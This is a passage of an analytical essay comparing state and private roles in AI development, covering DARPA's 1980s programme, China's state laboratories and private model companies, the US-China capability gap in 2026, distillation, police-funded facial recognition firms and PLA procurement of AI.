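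DARPA's programme also missed many of its aims. The agency had justified it to Congress by its military uses, with a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* traces the trouble to an assumption that existing methods for reasoning, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster. Sixty institutions had worked on many different projects, but most of the projects depended on that assumption. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, and a new head of its computing office cut AI funding deeply.

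Still, some of the programme's work outlasted it. Speech recognition went well, and research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later ones. DARPA also paid for DART, a planning tool that the American military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. Unlike ICOT's demonstrations, DART had a user with an urgent problem.

### Private companies made the same bet

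Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the favourite language of American AI researchers. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) lists among the causes the cost of the hardware, the rapid improvement of ordinary chips, the companies' failure to notice the rise of the personal computer, and products that did not work with customers' existing systems. Nearly all of these problems also applied to ICOT's machines, so private companies made much the same mistake as the Japanese government.

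Ministries were not alone in overlooking neural networks, which a leading American textbook of 1983 dismissed in two sentences. The private failures were also partly connected to the public ones, because government spending had helped to inflate the AI boom in which the companies raised their money.

In the same years, private start-ups were also selling relational databases, another idea from university and company laboratories whose practicality was disputed. These became standard in large firms, but the Lisp machine makers lost their customers within a few years of finding them. ICOT's machines were never for sale, and MITI kept paying for new ones until 1992.

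## China's state laboratories and its private AI companies

China's government has spread its support for AI across several laboratories, hundreds of investment funds and competing city governments, whereas Japan's trade ministry backed one institute and one method. State laboratories built some of the first very large Chinese language models, but since 2023 the Chinese models closest to the American frontier have come from companies. Observers disagree about how much the state helped those companies, and the amount of help varied considerably from one company to the next.

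### The 2017 plan

The State Council put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of its July 2017 plan for AI. The ministry had little need for new ways to raise money. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Chinese authorities were already creating an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan directed this system towards AI. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan can't explain the whole jump, because it came out halfway through 2017 and private and foreign investors also put in substantial sums.

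In 2017, China's leaders thought of AI as a set of particular uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese companies did well at these, and by 2020 many in the Party believed that the country had largely caught up with the United States. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they saw that China had fallen behind in a branch of AI that the planners had not anticipated. The planners could hardly have done so, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, only a month before the 2017 plan.

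### Wu Dao and PanGu

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in late 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. The non-profit institute draws on researchers from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, BAAI gathered about a hundred scientists under Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, to build a Chinese counterpart called Wu Dao ("enlightenment").

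Wu Dao 2.0, which BAAI presented on 1 June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (weights), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.6 trillion for Google's Switch Transformer. The comparison with GPT-3 is misleading because Wu Dao was a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the parameters among many sub-networks and uses only a few sub-networks for each word. GPT-3 used all of its parameters for every word. A model with 100 experts that uses one per word does roughly as much work per word as an ordinary model a hundredth of its size.

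BAAI reported that Wu Dao matched or beat the best published results, some of them held by OpenAI and Google, on nine tests. Several of Wu Dao's results appear to have come from smaller component models rather than the giant full system, which no outside evaluator is known to have tested. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua and the company Zhipu released in August 2022, is a better indication of quality. It grew out of one of those components, and its developers reported that it did slightly better than the original GPT-3 on several tests. By the time of its release, GPT-3 was 26 months old and OpenAI had just finished training GPT-4.

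A state laboratory noticed the right method within months and for a while had the world's largest model by parameter count, yet its models were about two years behind. Its sponsors may have liked parameter counts because officials can understand and publicise them without testing anything.

BAAI now mostly publishes smaller open models. The best known are its BGE models, which turn text into numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. The American government put the academy on its export blacklist in March 2025. BAAI probably contributed most to the frontier through its people. Tang Jie co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who had worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

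Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen also dates from 2018 and has provincial and city backing. In April 2021 it and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors. Few models of that size had been trained on non-American chips. The developers published benchmark scores only for versions of up to 13 billion parameters, and compared them with another small Chinese model, so the published results don't show how the largest version compared with GPT-3. Huawei went on to use the PanGu name for its commercial models. Later in 2021 the laboratory lent its machines to Baidu for another large model. It now works largely as a computing centre and is part of the national network that links such centres.

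### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the telecom companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest publication record of the state laboratories. Recorded Future counted 141 of its papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024, which put it 11th among the world's institutions. The laboratory has released open-weight language models called InternLM since 2023, and image-reading models called InternVL. The models were respectable for their size, but the first InternLM models came out months after GPT-4 and were far weaker.

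Much of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work now serves other developers. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of benchmarks, and leads a national working group on standards for large models whose members include Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work built on Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a private company.

The state telecom companies have gone further in this direction. China Telecom trained a 115-billion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips in 2024, and China Mobile has a family of models called Jiutian, but neither has been near the top of the Chinese rankings. China Telecom had two papers at NeurIPS in the four years that Recorded Future examined. When DeepSeek's R1 became famous in early 2025, all three big state operators hurried to offer it to their cloud customers.

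### Who founded and paid for the companies

| Company | Start | Founders | Main early money | Links to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models since 2023) | 1999, Hangzhou | Jack Ma and partners | Online retail, foreign and Chinese shareholders | Joint laboratory with Zhejiang province |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai | 2019, Beijing | Tsinghua researchers, including Tang Jie | Venture capital, technology companies | University spin-off, several city investment funds |
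| MiniMax | 2021, Shanghai | Yan Junjie, formerly of the AI company SenseTime | Venture capital, Tencent, Alibaba | Founder's doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Moonshot AI | 2023, Beijing | Yang Zhilin and fellow Tsinghua graduates | Venture capital, above all Alibaba | Founder's work on Wu Dao |
| DeepSeek | 2023, Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Founder's degrees from Zhejiang University |

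DeepSeek is the most clearly private of these companies. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in October 2022, and Liang paid for the laboratory out of the fund's profits, without outside capital in its early years. But by July 2026 it had raised billions in funding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). R1 apparently surprised China's leaders, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They then invited leading AI developers to high-level Party meetings, which suggests that the state sought out DeepSeek after its success.

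Moonshot and MiniMax are conventional start-ups. Alibaba bought about a third of Moonshot in 2024, so Moonshot's most important backer was a bigger private company. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) credits the private sector with the vast majority of the country's generative AI development. It lists the investors still willing to back the sector, mainly venture capital firms and the investment arms of technology companies. One of them, Shenzhen Venture Capital, appears to be the firm that the Shenzhen city government set up in 1999, so some of this investment may be public money.

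Alibaba is a listed company with commercial aims, and it denies allegations of ties to state bodies. The state can still do it serious harm. In 2021 regulators fined it $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, after halting the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group shortly before it was due. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies around that time.

Zhipu is the hardest to classify. It came out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and its co-founder, Tang Jie, was leading Wu Dao for a state institute while the company was getting started. In March 2025 funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together invested about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). Zhipu also has many private shareholders, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Nothing public indicates that officials choose its research goals, so it seems state-backed rather than state-led. Hindustan Times'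 *China is having another AI moment* reports that when Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would reach the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

### What 6,000 filings reveal

Since 2023, developers in China have had to file any generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian used these records to identify who builds AI there. The study covers more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 from two registers. One lists generative AI services and separates developers who train or adapt a model from those who only deploy someone else's. The other lists specific functions, such as generating video or a synthetic voice.

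Private companies have made most of the filings every year, for both developing and deploying models. They include companies outside the AI industry, such as the tutoring business TAL, and a few foreign ones, such as Tesla. State bodies have become more active but remain secondary. Among the most active state-owned companies, the computer maker Inspur had seven models on the register, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and public bodies mostly built narrow tools, such as "CivilGPT", made by Tongji University's civil engineers, and a Guangxi government office's model for the law of China and South-East Asia. Qian concludes that state bodies fill gaps that private firms ignore, rather than competing for the frontier.

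Local governments influenced the filings more than their own entries suggest. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities pay similar rewards. The Xuhui reward exceeds the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model, which gives companies a good reason to file. Five provinces, all rich enough to pay well, account for over 80% of models developed and deployed. Some companies probably filed for the subsidy, so the private majority is partly a result of public spending.

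The register also has large gaps. It lists families of models rather than versions, so everything DeepSeek has released is a single entry and counts the same as a hospital's chatbot. Approval usually takes two to five months, so the dates are late. Companies need not file tools they use internally, models they offer only abroad, or military systems. A count of filings can therefore show that private firms are the most numerous developers of public AI, but not that they are the best, which requires test results, or that there is no large undisclosed state project.

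### How far behind in 2026

The newest measurements appear to contradict each other. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". A few weeks later, the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind and that the gap was widening.

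Stanford's claim relies on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The Next Web (2026) reported that the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower score, but that percentage is arbitrary because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 1.6% without changing the differences between scores, which are what predict the votes. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a model that leads by 39 points should win about 56% of votes.

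A 56% chance of winning a vote is a narrow lead, so the two countries are close on what ordinary users notice in a chat. Votes are a poor measure of how the models handle difficult work, because both can answer most questions that people type into a chatbot. CAISI's benchmarks included hard tasks in programming, hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was weakest.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, falls in between, with an average lag of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to 14 months. In a separate analysis in May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so the true figure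 was probably at least three months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts the lag for China as a whole at six to seven months.

| Source | Period of data | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
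| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Votes by chatbot users | 39 points (2.7%) |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 and leading American models | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro, nine benchmarks including private ones | about 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | China overall | 6 to 7 months |

Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the index of the private firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed about the same. It suggested that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. That is possible, but CAISI's choice of tests is enough to explain most of the difference. On hacking tasks the gap has narrowed. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten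 at the start of 2025.

Any of these numbers can go out of date within weeks. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the United States and 47 for China, four months after Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Earlier in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

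Together, the figures support a lag of roughly four to eight months for the best Chinese models in 2026. The state laboratories must be further behind, since they trail the private companies, but none of these evaluators has estimated their lag separately.

### Distillation of American models

Chinese developers may trail American ones by only a short time partly because they can train on American models' answers. Frontier laboratories now teach models many of their skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning takes more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that trains its model on a finished model's answers gets much of the skill without the trial and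 error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Companies routinely train models on the output of their own existing models. The American complaint is that Chinese firms use other companies' models this way, against the terms of service. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The output of Chinese models also measurably resembles that of American ones, and Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. These introductions are weak evidence, because the internet is now full of text from American chatbots and a model can pick up the names there.

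When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. When Americans accused Moonshot of distillation and of training on restricted chips in third countries, China's embassy called the charge entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). General denials don't really rebut a count of messages, but the count comes from a competitor and measures what the firms collected, not what they learned from it.

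Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese developers are similar. Saif Khan, a Washington policy researcher, thinks the gap could almost double without it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that American developers use about 16 times as much computing for training, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Their actual lead on Epoch's index is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

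If the institute reached its figure by subtracting the effect of computing, it attributed everything else to distillation, including the effect of good Chinese research. ChinaTalk arrives at nearly the same figure, 13 to 14 months, but calls the cause "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in a leader's slipstream. The term covers all the advantages of being second, including reading American papers, using proven methods, buying the same training exercises more cheaply, and espionage. These advantages, which the engineers who copied IBM would have recognised, are a more plausible explanation of the missing months than distillation alone.

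Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that if the United States stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its export controls, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has since made distillation harder, and says this has cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue. It doubts the measures will last. If they do, and other American companies achieve the same, China's lag should grow noticeably during 2027; if it does not, the estimates were too high.

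### Did the state help or get in the way?

The case against the state begins with its crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, which officials felt free to carry out partly because they thought China had already caught up in AI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and model outputs were true. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder.

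These rules probably explain little of the present lag. Recorded Future judged that they slow only developers who want to offer a product to the public, and that they are unlikely to hold back frontier research. Since developers seldom refile when they update a model, the review, which takes two to five months, mostly delays a company's first release.

A more serious criticism is that local subsidies scatter scarce chips and people, when a state's main advantage should be its ability to pool them. Triolo and Schaefer counted about 50 companies building models in 2024, most of them struggling for investment and computing power. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the country needed only two or three good ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

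If Beijing had picked a national champion in 2021, the obvious choice would have been BAAI. In early 2023 it would probably have been Baidu. It is hard to imagine a ministry choosing DeepSeek, a hedge fund's side project in Hangzhou. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the number of Chinese laboratories is a strength, since dozens of them take turns in the lead while the United States depends on three.

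The opposite reading is that the companies' success depends on state support. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), to which provinces are asked to contribute, and a programme that sends computing work from the coast to data centres in western provinces with cheap power. Cities also offer "compute vouchers" that typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, home of both DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million and pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open. Recorded Future estimates that public-private funds invest about $16 billion a year in companies likely to be working on AI. The Carnegie Endowment adds that censorship and regulation shielded Chinese firms from their main Western competitors at home.

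The dates weaken part of this argument. The central government first encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and the national fund dates from 2025. All five companies were already building models before either existed, so these schemes could have helped them grow but can't have created them. The western data centre programme began in 2022, but cheap electricity helps only those who have chips to run on it. In her December 2026 essay on the American debate, Qian points out that almost two-thirds of China's electricity goes to industry and that the country lacks advanced chips and memory.

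State universities have a much better claim. Tsinghua and Peking University had more papers at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024 than any other institutions in the world, with 643 and 458. Every founder of a start-up in the table above studied or taught at a state university or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhipu and Moonshot also have roots in BAAI. ICOT's defenders in Tokyo also pointed to the engineers it had trained, but few of those engineers founded important companies. China had investors ready to back people with this kind of training, and one of them, High-Flyer, could pay all of a start-up's costs itself.

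Chinese universities have also trained staff for American laboratories. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and people of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the leading researchers in the United States that year. State education is therefore a good explanation for China's strong private companies, but it gives little reason to expect China to overtake the United States, where so many of its graduates work.

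Beijing may not much mind trailing. Chan, a China specialist, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world than about the race to the frontier. This fits a State Council plan of August 2025, which aims for AI to reach 70% of six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030 and does not mention competition with the United States. Results were slower to appear. By November 2025 public hospitals had registered five AI medical assistants and state-controlled banks seven customer service bots, and only three entries by state-linked bodies or companies resembled an agent that could carry out tasks by itself. The register omits systems for internal use, so the true number is higher, perhaps much higher.

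## State demand and Chinese facial recognition companies

Facial recognition is the strongest example of state support advancing AI. Chinese companies such as SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk became leaders in the field in the late 2010s, when police forces and local governments were among their most important customers. The government bought their products in large quantities and gave them access to images of faces that private companies could not have collected on their own, but it did not run the companies or choose their methods.

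### What a police contract provides

In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, hired a company to build a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, use contracts like this one to explain how government purchases might help a company sell to private customers. The contract brings in revenue and gives the company's engineers access to police data. A facial recognition program learns from many pictures of the same people taken from different angles, and street cameras supply these in huge numbers. Once the company has trained a program to follow a suspect from camera to camera, it can adapt the program to follow shoppers around a store.

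Police work can also get in the way of private sales, since engineers who are busy with a police system cannot write software for shops. The economists therefore split the effect into four parts. Let q be the company's output of commercial software and F the function that turns its inputs into software. The inputs are government data (g), private data (p), tools that both kinds of work share (s), and the staff and machines left for commercial work (n). Then

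Δq/Δg = ∂F/∂g + ∂F/∂p · Δp/Δg + ∂F/∂s · Δs/Δg + ∂F/∂n · Δn/Δg

The data raise output directly (∂F/∂g) and through better shared tools. The terms for private data and staff can lower it, because the company may gather less data of its own and move people to the police project. If private data would have served just as well, the total effect can be zero.

### Prefectures with many cameras and few

To measure the effect, the economists listed 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and searched for their names in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts with police and related agencies. Chinese companies must register new software with the industry ministry, so the economists could also count each company's releases, and they trained a program to sort the releases by intended customer.

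The economists compared companies that won contracts with each other, not with companies that won none, because police forces probably choose the better companies. They called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surrounding counties) with more surveillance cameras per head than the median, and "data-scarce" if it came from one with fewer. They then measured how each company's output changed after its first police contract.

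Three years after receiving a contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had released an estimated 5.8 extra commercial products and those with data-rich contracts 7.7. The difference of 1.9 is the estimated effect of the additional data and equals about 20% of what the companies had produced before the contract. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Companies also submitted lower bids for data-rich contracts, which suggests that they valued the data.

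By these figures, about three-quarters of the increase came with any police contract, regardless of how many cameras the prefecture had. Some of that was probably due to revenue or reputation, and some may have been growth that would have happened anyway. Data-scarce prefectures also supplied some data, so the remaining quarter may understate how much data contributed.

The result held up when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, excluded contracts from companies' home provinces, and controlled for contract value and prefecture wealth. It is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the estimates for earlier dates are smaller and less certain. The study counts releases without measuring how good they were or whether they made money, and the sorting program identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. Beraja and colleagues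 inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not observe any company reusing police video.

### Contracts after protests

Bombardini's (2021) *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)* credited an early version of this study and a related paper from the same group with being the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important spillovers into commercial AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the group's other study, examines whether purchases made to keep political control have the same benefit. It uses the same companies and contracts, so it is not independent confirmation.

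The economists added data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database of events extracted from news reports. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. Richer or faster-growing places might have both more unrest and more police purchases, so the economists also predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether crowds gather but should give the police no other reason to buy software. This method gave an effect of 0.38, but it involves a random step, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24.

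The purchases seem to have reduced unrest, which gave the police a reason to keep buying. When the weather favoured protest, the increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger.

Companies that won their first police contract after a quarter of above-median unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were commercial. Police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products than contracts with public banks, hospitals and schools in prefectures with similar unrest. This comparison is meant to separate the effect of police work from that of government contracts in general.

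That figure falls to 2.0 after controlling for company size and contract value, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An estimate based on the weather is 1.6, which is distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues object that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because a large payment is one way a contract helps. This is fair, but it implies that money may explain much of the advantage of police contracts in this study.

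Winning a police contract also made companies 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few companies export. Companies without contracts do not appear to have suffered. The data cover only facial recognition, so it is unclear from them whether police demand drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. It may have, since ChatGPT surprised China's leaders, who had neglected that branch of AI. The economists also describe the new products as small inventions using an existing technology, not breakthroughs.

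### How good the companies were

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates facial recognition programs from any country, which provides an outside test of whether the companies were among the best in the world. Software counts cannot show this, and BAAI's Wu Dao model never had such a test. NIST's one-to-one test checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. Its one-to-many test searches for a face in a large database, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran it on 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. NIST holds the rate of false matches at a fixed level, such as one in a million, and reports how often each program misses a true match.

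Yitu came first and Megvii fifth in NIST's one-to-one facial recognition test in 2018, according to *Yitu takes top spot on NIST facial recognition vendor test leaderboard* in the trade publication Biometric Update. *AI-tocracy* reports a later ranking in which Chinese companies held the top four places. In April 2022, SenseTime and CloudWalk led the one-to-many test, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*.

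The latest rounds date from September to November 2026. The table combines three Biometric Update articles: *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* and, for the one-to-many test, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

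| Test in 2026 | Leader and share of true matches missed | Best result from SenseTime, Megvii or CloudWalk |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, two visa photos | CloudWalk and Recognito, 0.06% | CloudWalk, joint first |
| One-to-one, two police mugshots | Four developers, 0.20% | SenseTime, 0.21% |
| One-to-one, visa and border photos | TrueSight and QazSmartVision.AI, 0.14% | SenseTime, 0.15% |
| One-to-one, self-service kiosk and border photos | SenseTime, 3.72% | SenseTime, first |
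| One-to-many, mugshots | Idemia | SenseTime, third |
| One-to-many, visa and border photos | Paravision | SenseTime, fourth |

The kiosk result is doubtful because the September account lists a newcomer, Sparktex International, far ahead at 0.53%, while the November account omits it. The accounts also differ on CloudWalk's score for pairs of border photos, which is 0.16% in September and 0.32% in November.

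Chinese companies are thus still in the leading group but no longer dominate it. The French company Idemia has an advantage in very large searches. In a database of 12 million people, it missed 1.11% of matches, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, while SenseTime missed about 1.95% even though its test allowed more false alarms. Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, another leader, also sell to governments, so Chinese companies are not the only ones with state customers.

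Newcomers can now match the established companies. TrueSight Laboratories, an American company that appears to have no website, tied for first place on several one-to-one tests with its first program. In an earlier round, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* listed the open-source project InsightFace among the top performers. Police contracts are unlikely to explain either result, so good training pictures may have become easier to get without the state's help. But these tests use still photos from visas, police stations and border crossings. The Chinese companies' special advantage was in street video, where they may still be ahead.

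### The state as researcher

The Chinese state also did research in this field. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen came second to Yitu in 2018, and CloudWalk began as an offshoot of the Academy. But the Shenzhen institute does not appear among the leaders in any of the 2026 accounts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a state university, was on version 10 of its one-to-one program by November, but is not among them either.

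This comparison is rough because a state institute may stop competing once its researchers have founded a company. Still, it matches the pattern among Chinese language model developers, where state institutions trained the people and private companies built the best products. The two econometric studies add evidence that government purchases helped companies in a way that public research alone might not have. Police forces knew what they wanted and could choose among competing suppliers, whereas ICOT in Tokyo had no customers.

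### Sanctions, losses and language models

American sanctions seem to have hurt the companies' finances more than their technology. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to them. In 2021 the Treasury also named SenseTime a Chinese military-industrial company, citing software that it said could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong stock market listing that December, and in 2024 Megvii abandoned its attempt to list in Shanghai. But seven years after the first sanctions SenseTime was still near the top of NIST's facial recognition rankings, probably because the technology needs far less compute than a large language model.

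SenseTime lost 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in 2024. By then nearly two-thirds of its revenue came from generative AI, but other companies, including MiniMax, a start-up founded by a former SenseTime employee, were building the Chinese language models closest to the frontier. SenseTime's years of police contracts gave it no obvious advantage in generative AI.

### Why text differs from faces

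Those contracts were unlikely to help much. In facial recognition the state held the scarce input, large collections of labelled faces, whereas language models learn mostly from web pages, books and computer code, which any well-funded company can gather. They gain further skills through reinforcement learning or distillation, neither of which needs government data. In the formula above, private data replace government data, so the benefit of a data-rich contract may fall to zero. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said the government held 80% of the country's data, but a language model can learn little of general use from identity records or traffic video.

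The scarce inputs for language models are advanced chips and skilled engineers. The Chinese state trains many of the engineers but cannot supply enough chips.

The contract data in both studies end in 2019, before companies were selling chatbots, so this argument rests on the economists' model and not on a direct test. Part of their finding could still apply, because a ministry that buys a chatbot gives its developer money to spend on compute. But private customers and investors can provide money too, so this is a weaker argument for state support.

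State data could still matter in narrower fields. Beraja and colleagues mention health records and satellite measurements, which governments collect in quantities that companies cannot match. Armed forces also hold radar and sonar recordings that no company could gather for itself.

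## How the Chinese military obtains AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own universities and research institutes, and large state-owned companies build its weapons, but the best Chinese language models come from private companies. Whereas the Soviet armed forces had first pick of the chips made by a state industry, the PLA has to buy, download or copy much of its best AI from firms that earn most of their money from other customers.

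### Military-civil fusion and "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Unlike Deng's policy, it largely draws civilian firms and universities into military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces this history and describes two aims. The state wants technology to pass from civilian laboratories to the armed forces, and it wants outsiders to compete with the state conglomerates that have long had a near-monopoly on the arms business. Officials now use the term less often in public, though their aims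 appear unchanged.

The PLA wants AI for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. Its theorists divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization connects them through networks and sensors, and intelligentization applies AI to the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more accurately. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by attacking the sensors, networks and command posts that hold its forces together, and the PLA hopes AI will help find the weak points. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the AI the PLA needs, which gives it a practical reason to go to commercial suppliers.

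### Who wins the contracts

CSET's researchers collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched by keyword, used language models to sort the notices and extract names and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They counted anything that supports AI or autonomous technology as AI-related, including virtual reality trainers and data-processing systems. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, they studied the 338 that won two or more.

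| Type of supplier | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Other companies ("nontraditional vendors") | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The values leave out contracts with no published price, and the first contract count is an estimate from the other figures for state enterprises.

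State conglomerates won the big contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 through its many institutes, and seven universities with close ties to the arms industry won 114 in total. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua, where the language model company Zhipu began, won seven.

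The 243 nontraditional vendors are mostly small and young, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues put a company in this group if it does not report state ownership, which is a weak test of independence. Sichuan Tengden, for example, was founded in 2016 by a former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute and took large investments from two regional governments. It sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Tengden is a success for military-civil fusion, but its ties to the state make it hard to describe as a private company.

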